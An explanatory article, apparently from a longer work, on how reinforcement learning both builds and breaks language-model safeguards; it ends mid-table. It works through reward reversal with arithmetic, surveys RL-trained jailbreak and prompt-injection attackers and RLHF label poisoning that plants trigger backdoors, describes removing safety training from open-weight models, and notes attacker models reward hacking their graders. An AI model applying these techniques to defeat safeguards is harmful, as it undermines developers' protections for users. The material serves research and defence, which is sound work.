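# Reinforcement learning for and against AI safeguards: the shared method and who gains from it

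## One training method and its three uses

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use RL for many purposes, including safety. They give a model a high score when it refuses to help with something dangerous, or when it ignores an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page.

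The method works the same way whichever behaviour earns the high score. The same algorithm can train a second model to write messages that get past the first one's safeguards. It can also retrain the first model to drop them, if the person doing the training has a copy. Researchers have worked on both building and breaking safeguards since 2022. The algorithm alone doesn't determine which side gains more as training grows in scale, because its mathematics is very nearly symmetrical between the two. Much depends on who can train which model and on the resources each side needs to succeed. But the symmetry is simple enough to work out by hand, and understanding it makes most of the later disputes easier to follow.

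### How a score changes a model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces RL with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads a room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It switches at random at first, but over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The points are the reward, and the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

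A language model is already a policy before RL begins. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible reply and answers by drawing one of them. Training therefore starts from a capable model rather than from random actions. Lambert adds that the whole reply usually counts as one action, with one reward at the end. That reward can come from people, a learned reward model, another language model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer.

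The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. They then use RL to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

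The Bradley–Terry model is a standard assumption about how rewards relate to people's choices. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). A gap of 1 between the rewards means that people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

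If someone swaps the labels in a developer's collection of comparisons, so that every rejected answer becomes the preferred one, fitting a reward model to the swapped data gives the original reward with its sign reversed. People's judgements about which answers are dangerous, the costly part of the work, are therefore as useful to someone who wants the dangerous answers as to someone who wants to prevent them.

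The RL step looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a reply, r(x, y) is the reward for that reply, and π is the policy in training. E stands for the average over prompts and over the replies that π gives to them. π_ref is the reference policy, normally a copy of the model from just before RL began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average, over replies drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the policies agree, and it grows as π moves probability onto replies that were unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference and leaves it less free to follow the reward.

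Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty despite this drawback. A reward model is accurate only for answers roughly like those it was fitted to, so a policy that strays too far can earn high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps the replies varied. Without it, training can end in mode collapse, where the model repeats a few outputs that earn reward.

The problem has an exact solution:

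π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The left-hand side is the best possible policy under the penalty. To get it, the old model's probability for each reply is multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Reward and penalty affect the policy only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

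The exponential of a finite number is also never zero, so as long as β is above zero, the ideal result of safety training makes a harmful reply rare but still possible. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) base a statistical theory of attacks on a very similar assumption, that safety training does not eliminate the harmful material a model absorbed from its original training text. In support, they cite experiments that drew such material out of safety-trained models by asking directly and changing only how the software picked words from the model's probabilities.

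### Scoring each reply against its group

The formula describes the policy that training aims for, but an algorithm still has to approximate it from samples. One algorithm that both sides now use is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models in mathematics. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of replies to the same prompt, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and uses their average reward as the estimate. Without the second network, anyone who runs RL needs less memory and computing.

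Each reply i in the group then gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose three of four replies to a harmful request refuse and one complies, with a reward of +1 for refusing and −1 for complying. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58, and the compliant reply gets −1.73. If the rewards are reversed, the mean becomes −0.5, but the standard deviation stays at 0.87 because it measures only spread. Each refusal then gets an advantage of −0.58, and the compliant reply gets +1.73.

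Negating every reward in any group negates the mean and leaves the spread unchanged, so every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. An update that pushed the model towards refusal now pushes it equally hard towards compliance.

Reversing the reward exactly reverses the first update, because the policy and its reference are still the same model and neither GRPO's limit on updates nor its KL penalty has any effect yet. After that, the reversal is only approximate. GRPO limits how much a single round of updates can gain from changing any word's probability, and that limit does not act identically in the two directions. The KL penalty also keeps its sign whatever the reward is.

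*DeepSeekMath* also moved the penalty, which earlier methods subtracted from the reward, into a separate term in GRPO's training objective. The change was meant to keep the advantage calculation simple, but it also lets anyone delete the penalty without changing anything else.

### Reversing the reward

Suppose a model has only two replies to some harmful request, refusing and complying, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The developer sets a reward of +1 for refusing and −1 for complying, with β = 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of refusal by exp(2), or 7.39, and the probability of compliance by exp(−2), or 0.135. That gives 3.69 and 0.068, which rescale to a 98.2% probability of refusal and a 1.8% probability of compliance.

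Training stops short of 100% refusal because of the penalty. At 98.2%, the average reward is 0.964 and the penalty is 0.301, which leaves 0.663. A model that always refused would earn the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be 0.347, leaving only 0.653.

Now somebody else uses the trained model as the new reference and reverses the reward, keeping β the same. This divides the 98.2% probability of refusing by 7.39 and multiplies the 1.8% probability of not refusing by 7.39. Both come to 0.133, so after rescaling the model refuses exactly 50% of the time, as it did before the developer trained it.

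Safety training multiplied the odds of refusal by exp(4), or about 55, and reversal divided them by the same factor. The exponent 4 is the difference between the two rewards, divided by β.

In this example, the developer has a head start only if the attacker uses the same β. Reversing the reward then only restores the original model, which still refuses half the time. But an attacker who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also chooses the penalty. Halving β to 0.25 makes the reversal take refusal from 98.2% to 1.8%. Keeping β the same and running a second round, with the half-reversed model as the new reference, also gives 1.8%. *DeepSeekMath* already resets the reference this way at the start of every round in its iterative form of GRPO. With no penalty, the best policy under the reversed reward complies every time.

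Dropping the penalty is not unusual either. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out as a routine choice. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave it out of safety training itself. They argue that the reference in safety training is the unsafe model, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards the behaviour the developer wants to remove. To protect the model's general abilities, they instead restrict each update to directions that leave its internal processing of ordinary tasks almost unchanged.

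The same argument applies to an attacker, with the roles exchanged. In reward reversal, the reference is the safe model, and the penalty for departing from it is the only part of the objective that favours refusal. Whoever trains the model last chooses the reference and the weight of the penalty.

The head start does cause some delay. The formula describes where training ends up but not how long it takes, and GRPO can learn only from replies that appear in its samples. If the model refuses 98.2% of the time, about 86% of groups of eight replies contain no compliant reply. Every reply in such a group earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When one compliant reply does appear among seven refusals, however, the reversed reward gives it an advantage of 2.65, against −0.38 for each refusal. Compliance then becomes more common, so more groups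 contain a compliant reply and learning speeds up. A model that complied once in a million attempts would delay this kind of training for far longer.

The example is heavily simplified. Real models choose among a vast number of replies, and an attacker wants competent help, not just the absence of a refusal. It takes experiments to find out how easily real safeguards fail, and researchers have been running such experiments since 2023.

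### Who can train what

Reward reversal requires access to a model's weights, or something close to it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on language models partly by the access they need, and calls the ability to change a model's parameters "model control". An attacker can get it by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain and retrain, or by using a service that lets customers fine-tune a company's model. Many of the most capable models are available only through a service that answers queries, so an attacker can't retrain them unless the company offers that option.

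An attacker without the target model's weights can still use RL to train a different model. This attacker model is the policy, and its outputs are messages to the target, which does not change. According to NIST, an attacker with a good classifier of harmful output can use the classifier's verdicts as the reward for training a model that generates attacks. This requires only query access to the target, and nobody has to refine the attacks by hand.

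*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, gives the reward used by two leading methods of this kind, which is 1 if the target carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. The advantage is again the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. The study also uses RL to train the defending agent.

The arithmetic of reversal does not apply to attacker models, because reversal changes how the target replies to a given prompt, whereas an attacker model searches for a different prompt. The safety objective is an average over the prompts in the developer's training set, so a model can score well on it and still respond poorly to other prompts. The 98.2% in the worked example applies to one request in one wording. According to NIST, one known weakness of safety training is that it does not cover some inputs the model can understand. Training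 rewards an attacker model for finding those inputs.

| Use | What it trains | What it rewards | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety RL | The target | Refusing harmful requests; completing the user's task while ignoring planted instructions | The target's weights |
| RL on an attacker model | A separate model that writes inputs | Inputs that make the target fail | Queries to the target, and for some attacks control of material that the target reads |
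| Reward reversal | The target, or a copy of it | Behaviour that safety training punished | The target's weights, or a fine-tuning service that permits it |

Authors use several terms for the inputs that an attacker model writes, and define them somewhat differently. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Su and colleagues divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information at stake (their example is a tutorial on making a cake), and a query, which is the wording around it. A jailbreak keeps the concept and changes the query. Suppose a bakery has trained its chatbot to keep its cake recipe secret. The chatbot refuses a customer who asks for the recipe, but may reveal it to one who asks for a short story in which a baker reads it aloud to an apprentice.

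Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. In the direct form, the user types these instructions, and they conflict with higher-priority ones such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's operator gives the model. If the bakery's system prompt limits the chatbot to discussing cakes, a customer who types that the limit has been lifted and asks for a poem about trains is attempting a direct injection. The term describes how the instructions reach the model, so a direct injection is also a jailbreak if its goal is to get past a restriction on output.

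In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, without needing access to the conversation. For example, a user might innocently ask an assistant to summarise online reviews of a bakery, one of which contains an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a rival shop. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

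He and colleagues point out that refusing is enough to stop a jailbreak but not to handle indirect injection. If an assistant asked to summarize reviews stops when it finds a suspicious one, it blocks the attack but fails the user. It has to ignore the planted line and still use the other reviews. A reward that counts only blocked attacks can therefore teach over-refusal, the habit of refusing or abandoning legitimate tasks for safety reasons. Safety RL against indirect injection has to reward finishing the task as well.

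Attacker models can also be used for red-teaming, which means attacking a system for its owner's benefit, to find its failures and fix them. The bakery might pay a tester to spend a week trying to get the recipe out of its chatbot. An attacker model can do the same job and produce thousands of successful attacks. The developer can then train the target on those attacks to resist them, which is called adversarial training. OpenAI trained the attacker model *GPT-Red* (2026) to find weaknesses in its own models before their wider release.

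## 2022 to early 2025: The first models trained to write attacks

RL attackers began as a testing tool. In 2022, companies mostly relied on people to provoke their chatbots into misbehaving, which was slow and left gaps. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead. Both the attacker and the target ran on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where most of the team worked. The target had a hand-written prompt that made it answer as a chatbot, but no safety RL, so it was easy to attack by later standards.

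A third model, with 1.4 billion parameters, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The researchers had trained it on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

At first they only prompted the attacker for questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked, and finally trained it with RL. The reward was −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, so it rose from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 4.6 at p = 0.99. A KL penalty kept the attacker close to its fine-tuned starting point, to stop it from generating the same question over and over.

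With the weakest penalty tested, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. With a stronger penalty, the attacker wrote questions that were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

This narrowness matters more to a tester than to a real attacker, who needs only one question that works. Perez and colleagues listed that asymmetry first among outside attackers' advantages. Outsiders may also look for harms that the developer's classifier doesn't cover, and attacks that work on one model often work on another. The developer, they noted, has unlimited queries, access to the weights and training data, and knowledge of the system that outsiders lack. They thought its most important advantage was perhaps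 the chance to find and fix failures before anyone else does. They also suggested training attacker and target together, which other researchers later tried.

### Rewarding variety

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains part of the narrowing. It multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose two attacks start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 0.1, and 148 times as likely when β = 0.02.

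According to the formula, attacks with equal rewards should keep their original proportions. In practice they often don't, because the policy learns only from the attacks it happens to sample during training. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue that once a policy finds a few attacks that work, RL reinforces those few, and nothing in the objective rewards finding others. Raising β restores some variety, but it also keeps the policy close to a model that is not very good at attacking.

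Their remedy was to pay for novelty directly. The attacker's training objective became:

E[R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x | z) + Σ λ_i · B_i(x)]

Here z is the prompt that the attacker receives, x is the attack it writes, and R(y) is the harmfulness of the target's reply y. The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which is larger for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write. Each B_i is a novelty reward. One falls as the attack shares more word sequences with earlier attacks, and another falls as its meaning gets closer to theirs. The λs set the weight of each term. The reward for a successful attack therefore falls each time the attacker repeats it.

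Hong and colleagues used a tiny attacker, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When the target's task was to continue a piece of text, curiosity made the attacks more varied without making them less effective. Against two models that follow instructions, it made the attacks both more varied and more effective, perhaps because working attacks were harder to find there, so a wider search helped more. The entropy bonus alone and a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, each produced much less variety than the novelty rewards.

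The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies that a classifier rated toxic from Llama2-7b-chat, a model that Meta had trained with RLHF and that had scored 0% for toxicity on a standard set of prompts. But most of the example replies that Hong and colleagues print are muddled rather than abusive. The classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that they were a language model and so couldn't become a doctor. At least some of the 196 prompts probably exposed errors in the classifier rather than in Llama's safeguards. Training doesn't teach the attacker to distinguish between the two, because both earn the same reward.

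*DiveR-CT* (2024), which introduced a later method for training varied attackers, reports that novelty rewards encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. Researchers were still studying mode collapse in attackers in autumn 2026.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead got variety by having an ordinary language model write thousands of attack goals, each with its own test of success. One goal was to make the target urge the user to exercise every day. A judge model reads the target's reply and answers whether it does this, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the reward. RL then trains the attacker to achieve the goal given in its prompt.

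Using a separate test for each case made it possible to train attackers for indirect prompt injection. A single classifier cannot supply the reward, because the same reply may suit one user's request but indicate a successful attack in another conversation.

The attacker also made several attempts at each goal, five in a row during training, and could see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, it got a higher reward for an attack that differed from the earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues removed whatever reflected the goal before measuring the difference, so the attacker had to change its tactics and not just its topic. They multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty therefore gets 0.09, and one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25, whereas adding the scores would give each attack 1.

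The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, since a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks. In the injection tests, the attackers trained on instructions planted in web pages, and were then tested on new goals with instructions planted in the output of software tools. Prompting alone succeeded 2% of the time. RL with generated goals raised the success rate to 32%, and training over several attempts raised it to 42%. Rewarding new tactics specifically lowered the rate to 35% but made the attacks more varied in style.

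The table below compares the jailbreak test results with those of earlier methods. A higher variety score means the attacks differ more from one another. The last column uses each goal's own test instead of OpenAI's general classifier of harmful text.

| Attacker | Success by the general classifier | Variety score | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1% | 0.24 | – |
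| RL with the general classifier as reward | 96% | 0.02 | 0% |
| RL with curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 1% |
| RL with generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 15% |
| RL with generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 3% |
| The same, with a reward for new tactics | 79% | 0.14 | 3% |

Plain RL again produced very effective attacks, but they were almost entirely repetitive. The newer methods were somewhat less successful but produced several times the variety. The figure for curiosity is unreliable because its success varied enormously between three training runs.

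The last column shows that the attackers mostly ignored their goals. In these tests, half of the reward for success came from the goal's own test and half from the general classifier. An attacker could therefore earn half the reward by satisfying the classifier alone, and training usually produced attackers that did only that. This was not possible in the injection tests, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge the wider risk of reward hacking, in which an attacker earns its reward by exploiting the grader instead of the target.

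### Attacks on safety-trained models

The classifiers in the early work accepted any offensive reply, regardless of the question. But someone who wants to misuse a chatbot usually needs an answer to a particular question. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) designed its attacker, RLbreaker, to get such answers. A model without safety training first answers each harmful question. The reward then measures how close in meaning the target's reply is to that reference answer, so a toxic but irrelevant reply earns little.

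RLbreaker's policy is a small network that takes a numerical summary of the current prompt and picks one of five operations, such as rephrasing, shortening or expanding it. A helper model, GPT-3.5-turbo, applies the operation to write a new prompt, which goes to the target. This repeats up to five times before the attacker starts again from another prompt. Picking from five operations is a much smaller search than picking every word from a full vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues made the policy choose individual words under the same reward, it never succeeded.

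GPT-4 judged whether the target had answered each test question. Against Llama2-70b-chat, a larger version of Meta's safety-trained model, RLbreaker succeeded on 52.5% of the questions, while the best of five earlier attacks succeeded on 15%. That attack also used a helper model to rewrite prompts, but it picked its operations at random. RLbreaker's success fell considerably when it was made to choose at random, so the learned choices seem to account for much of the gain. RLbreaker's lead was much smaller on GPT-3.5-turbo, at 37% to 30%.

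Simple defences only partly protected against RLbreaker. On Llama2-7b-chat, it succeeded 74% of the time without a defence and 69% of the time when a filter rejected prompts that looked unnatural. The same filter cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an earlier attack, from 46% to zero. Telling the target to rephrase each prompt before answering reduced RLbreaker's success rate to 49%. The policy trained against Llama2-7b-chat also worked on other models, but to varying degrees. It succeeded 75% of the time against Vicuna-7b, which had weaker safeguards, but only 29% of the time against Mixtral.

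RLbreaker needs only the target's replies. Other researchers attacked open-weight models by using the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. They usually searched for a prompt that made the target likely to begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement. The phrase was easy to work with, but a reply that began with it could still be harmless. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, had a more than 60% chance of starting with the phrase but then finished the reply harmlessly.

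They replaced the phrase with the average harmfulness of the target's actual replies:

maximize over x: E[reward(x, y)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the target's reply, and a judge model sets the reward between 0 and 1. If each reward is an accurate probability that the reply is harmful, the average reward is the probability that the prompt gets a harmful reply. In RL terms the target is the policy, but its weights stay fixed and the search changes only the prompt.

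The method samples a few replies to estimate which way to change the prompt. It compares each reply's reward with the average of the others, using a version of REINFORCE, an RL algorithm from 1992. If one of four replies is harmful and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the harmful reply gets a weight of +1 and each of the others gets −0.33. The search then favours changes that make the harmful reply more likely and the others less likely. At the start, when every reply is a refusal, the rewards are all equal and the comparison gives the search no direction. GRPO uses the same kind of comparison and has the same difficulty. Geisler and colleagues add the old phrase of agreement to the sample and adjust the comparison slightly, so that the search moves away from refusals even when it has found nothing harmful.

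The new objective made an existing search method much more successful, with few other changes to the method. On 200 harmful requests, its success rate rose from 35% to 73% against Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% against Llama 2 7B. The same judge supplied the reward and graded the final attacks, so some of this gain could have come from the judge's mistakes. A second search method used a different judge for the reward, and its success rate against Llama 3 8B still rose from 57% to 69%, but against Llama 2 7B it rose only from 17% to 22%.

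Low success under the old objective had made some defences look stronger than they were. One was circuit breakers, which retrain a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text. The paper's summary reports that the new objective raised success against this defence from 2% to 50%, but the two figures come from different tests. On the same set of requests, the new objective raised success from 2% to 23%. The 50% applies only to requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended Llama 3, and the search started from harmful replies that the undefended model had given.

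### Errors in the reward and errors in the policy

Meta had trained the Llama chat models to refuse harmful requests, but they still complied with some. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the reward behind safety training, which they argue ranks a harmful reply above a harmless one for some prompts. They describe jailbreaking as a search for those prompts.

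Developers rarely publish the rewards they use, so Xie and colleagues infer them from the model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt and disappears when one reply is compared with another. What remains, apart from the factor β, is the logarithm of how much training raised or lowered each reply's probability. They call this the implicit reward, and they measure the gap between a harmless reply y⁺ and a harmful reply y⁻:

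gap(x) = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

For the model whose safety training raised refusal from 50% to 98.2%, the gap is log(0.982/0.5) − log(0.018/0.5), or 4. A negative gap would mean training had favoured the harmful reply.

The gap predicts jailbreaks well. On Vicuna-13b, ranking attacks by the gap placed a successful attack ahead of a failed one 97% of the time, compared with 82% when ranking by the likelihood of a fixed harmful reply. An attack that searched for small gaps succeeded on 94% of test requests on that model within ten attempts, compared with 81% for the best earlier method. Xie and colleagues also tested models deliberately sabotaged so that a secret trigger phrase unlocked harmful replies. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger and nearly 99% of prompts with the correct trigger.

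Sabotage of this kind clearly makes the reward wrong, because it corrupts the feedback that the model learns from. Honest mistakes do similar damage on a smaller scale. Xie and colleagues cite tests in which reward models picked the better of two subtly different replies less than 80% of the time. A reward can also go wrong even when each part is sensible. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers penalize a model both for refusing harmless instructions and for giving harmful help, and an attacker can word a request so that the two penalties conflict.

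But a bad implicit reward doesn't prove that the original reward was bad. Xie and colleagues calculate it from the policy's own behaviour, so a policy that learned poorly from a good reward can produce the same negative gap. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that implicit rewards tend to generalize worse than separate reward models, even when both come from the same data and starting model. Anyone with the original reward model could check by using it to score the harmful reply, but outside researchers usually don't have it.

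Some jailbreaks also succeed where the gap is positive. On Llama2-7b-chat, the attack never produced a negative gap, yet it succeeded on 10.6% of requests within ten attempts. Some of these successes may be false, since Xie and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase. Others could be real even if the reward was correct. Suppose the original model complies with a certain wording of a request 99.9% of the time. Safety training with the correct reward, at the same strength as before, divides the odds of compliance by 55, from 999 to 1 down to about 18 to 1, so the trained model still complies 95% of the time. The gap is 4, the same as for the model that refused 98.2% of the time, because it measures only how much training changed the odds. This model still complies more often because it was much more likely to comply before training.

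Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe another failure that a correct reward wouldn't prevent. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. When Qi and colleagues forced the version without safety training to begin with a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they forced safety-trained models to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

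RLHF can produce this pattern because it scores only replies that the model itself writes. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a reply that starts harmfully. Training therefore can't teach it to stop partway through one, even if the reward model would score such a reply correctly.

The other cause that *Jailbroken* identifies is the narrow coverage of safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports that explanation with attacks that combine several techniques, each of which the model can resist on its own. Here too, the source of the failure is unclear, because the reward may be wrong on such unfamiliar inputs, or it may be right and the policy may never have trained on anything similar.

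Better labels and judges can correct a wrong reward, but a policy that was never trained on certain prompts or reply openings needs to train on them, however good its reward is. Qi and colleagues did this by adding examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The model became more resistant to several kinds of attack, although the developers' idea of a good reply hadn't changed. More than a year later, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reported that most safety training still relied too heavily on the first few tokens.

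## 2023 to 2026: Reversing safety training when the attacker holds the weights

An attacker who holds a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, instead of searching for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

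An attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning needs harmful answers to train on, and training the model to copy a small set of them can damage its other abilities. RL needs only prompts and a reward, and a developer's own safety data can provide the reward.

### Swapped preferences

An attacker can use a developer's safety comparisons to train harmful behaviour by swapping "preferred" and "rejected" throughout, which reverses the sign of the learned reward. Rosati and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this kind of retraining, in *Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks Is Difficult*. They used proximal policy optimization and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), Rosati and colleagues showed that such retraining can do more damage than harmful supervised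 fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, but report that RL easily got past defences built to withstand supervised fine-tuning.

An attacker without the weights can still swap a few labels if the developer hires them to compare answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The dishonest annotator writes harmful prompts that end in a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a reward that favors harmful answers only when the trigger is present, so that the finished chatbot behaves well unless someone types the word.

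They simulated the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using comparisons published by Anthropic. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Getting the behaviour into the chatbot itself was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data. During RL, the annotator can't choose or label the model's replies, because the reward model does the scoring. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often. They think poisoning 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker, although 3% was enough when the poisoned examples covered a single topic. Their simulation assumed that the developer used the same prompts in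 both stages of training and never checked the labels.

The backdoor was harder to plant with RL than with supervised fine-tuning. When the RL attack did work, the backdoor was more useful, because the trigger unlocked harmful replies even on topics that the poisoned data didn't cover. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't extend the effect to other topics.

More recent theory assumes the attacker can swap at most K of the dataset's N comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which no choice of K swaps can succeed, for a simplified form of DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers a training method for a developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong but knows an upper limit on how many are. Such limits make sense when the attacker is an annotator, but they don't help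 once a model is available for download, because whoever retrains it can swap all N comparisons.

### Reading the reward with either sign

An attacker may not need preference data if the developer has published the model both before and after safety training. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an implicit reward that measures how much safety training raised or lowered each reply's probability. Xie and colleagues used the same reward to study jailbreaks.

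Zhou and colleagues then look for the policy that makes this reward as small as possible while staying close to the base model. Putting −α · r into the formula for the best policy gives:

π_reversed(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · (π_base(y | x) / π_align(y | x))^α

Here π_base is the model before safety training and π_align is the model afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the reversal. In the earlier example, safety training raised the probability of refusal from 50% to 98.2%. With α = 1, the value for refusal is 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.982), or 0.255, and the value for compliance is 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.018), or 13.9. After rescaling, the reversed model complies 98.2% of the time. In theory, better safety training gives the attacker a stronger reversal. If safety training had raised refusal to 99.9%, the reversed model would comply 99.9%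 of the time.

This method involves no training. A program runs both models and combines their probabilities each time it picks the next token. This only approximates the formula, which applies to whole replies. The method also requires both models' full token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it suits open-weight models best.

Zhou and colleagues tested pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from four families. When instructed to behave maliciously, the safety-trained Llama 2 gave harmful replies 2% of the time and its base model 21%, averaged over harmful and harmless questions. Combining the two raised the rate to 37%. Across the four families, the combination gave harmful replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as the base model.

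The base model is the right comparison, because an attacker who has it already has a model without safety training. The extra harm is real but smaller than a jump from 2% to 37% would suggest. The classifiers that graded the replies also detected harmful text without measuring whether it offered competent help.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a series of models with increasingly strong safety rewards. As the theory predicts, the reversed models became more harmful as the safety training got stronger, but only up to a point. At the strongest setting, the reversed models tended to give brief replies with little harmful content, and ordinary retraining worked much better.

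A developer could make the method harder to use by keeping the base model private, but that wouldn't always be enough. Combining the safety-trained version of Llama 2 with the older Llama 1 base model produced harmful replies 33.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% for Llama 1 alone.

### Retraining with a judge

By 2025, researchers no longer needed comparisons to reverse the reward. They let the model answer harmful prompts, had a second model score how fully each reply complied, and used GRPO to reinforce the high-scoring replies. Liu and colleagues needed 64 prompts and no example answers, with a small open-weight model as the judge. Feng and colleagues used 4,000 prompts and a classifier of harmful text. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, needed only one prompt, a fairly mild request for fake news.

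Each study in the table used its own tests and graders, so the figures in different rows aren't directly comparable. The supervised figures for Feng and colleagues come from whichever setting made each model most harmful.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Harmful compliance | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Five, with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 64 | 9% before, 85% after supervised fine-tuning, 96% after RL | 82% before, 79% after supervised fine-tuning, 83% after RL |
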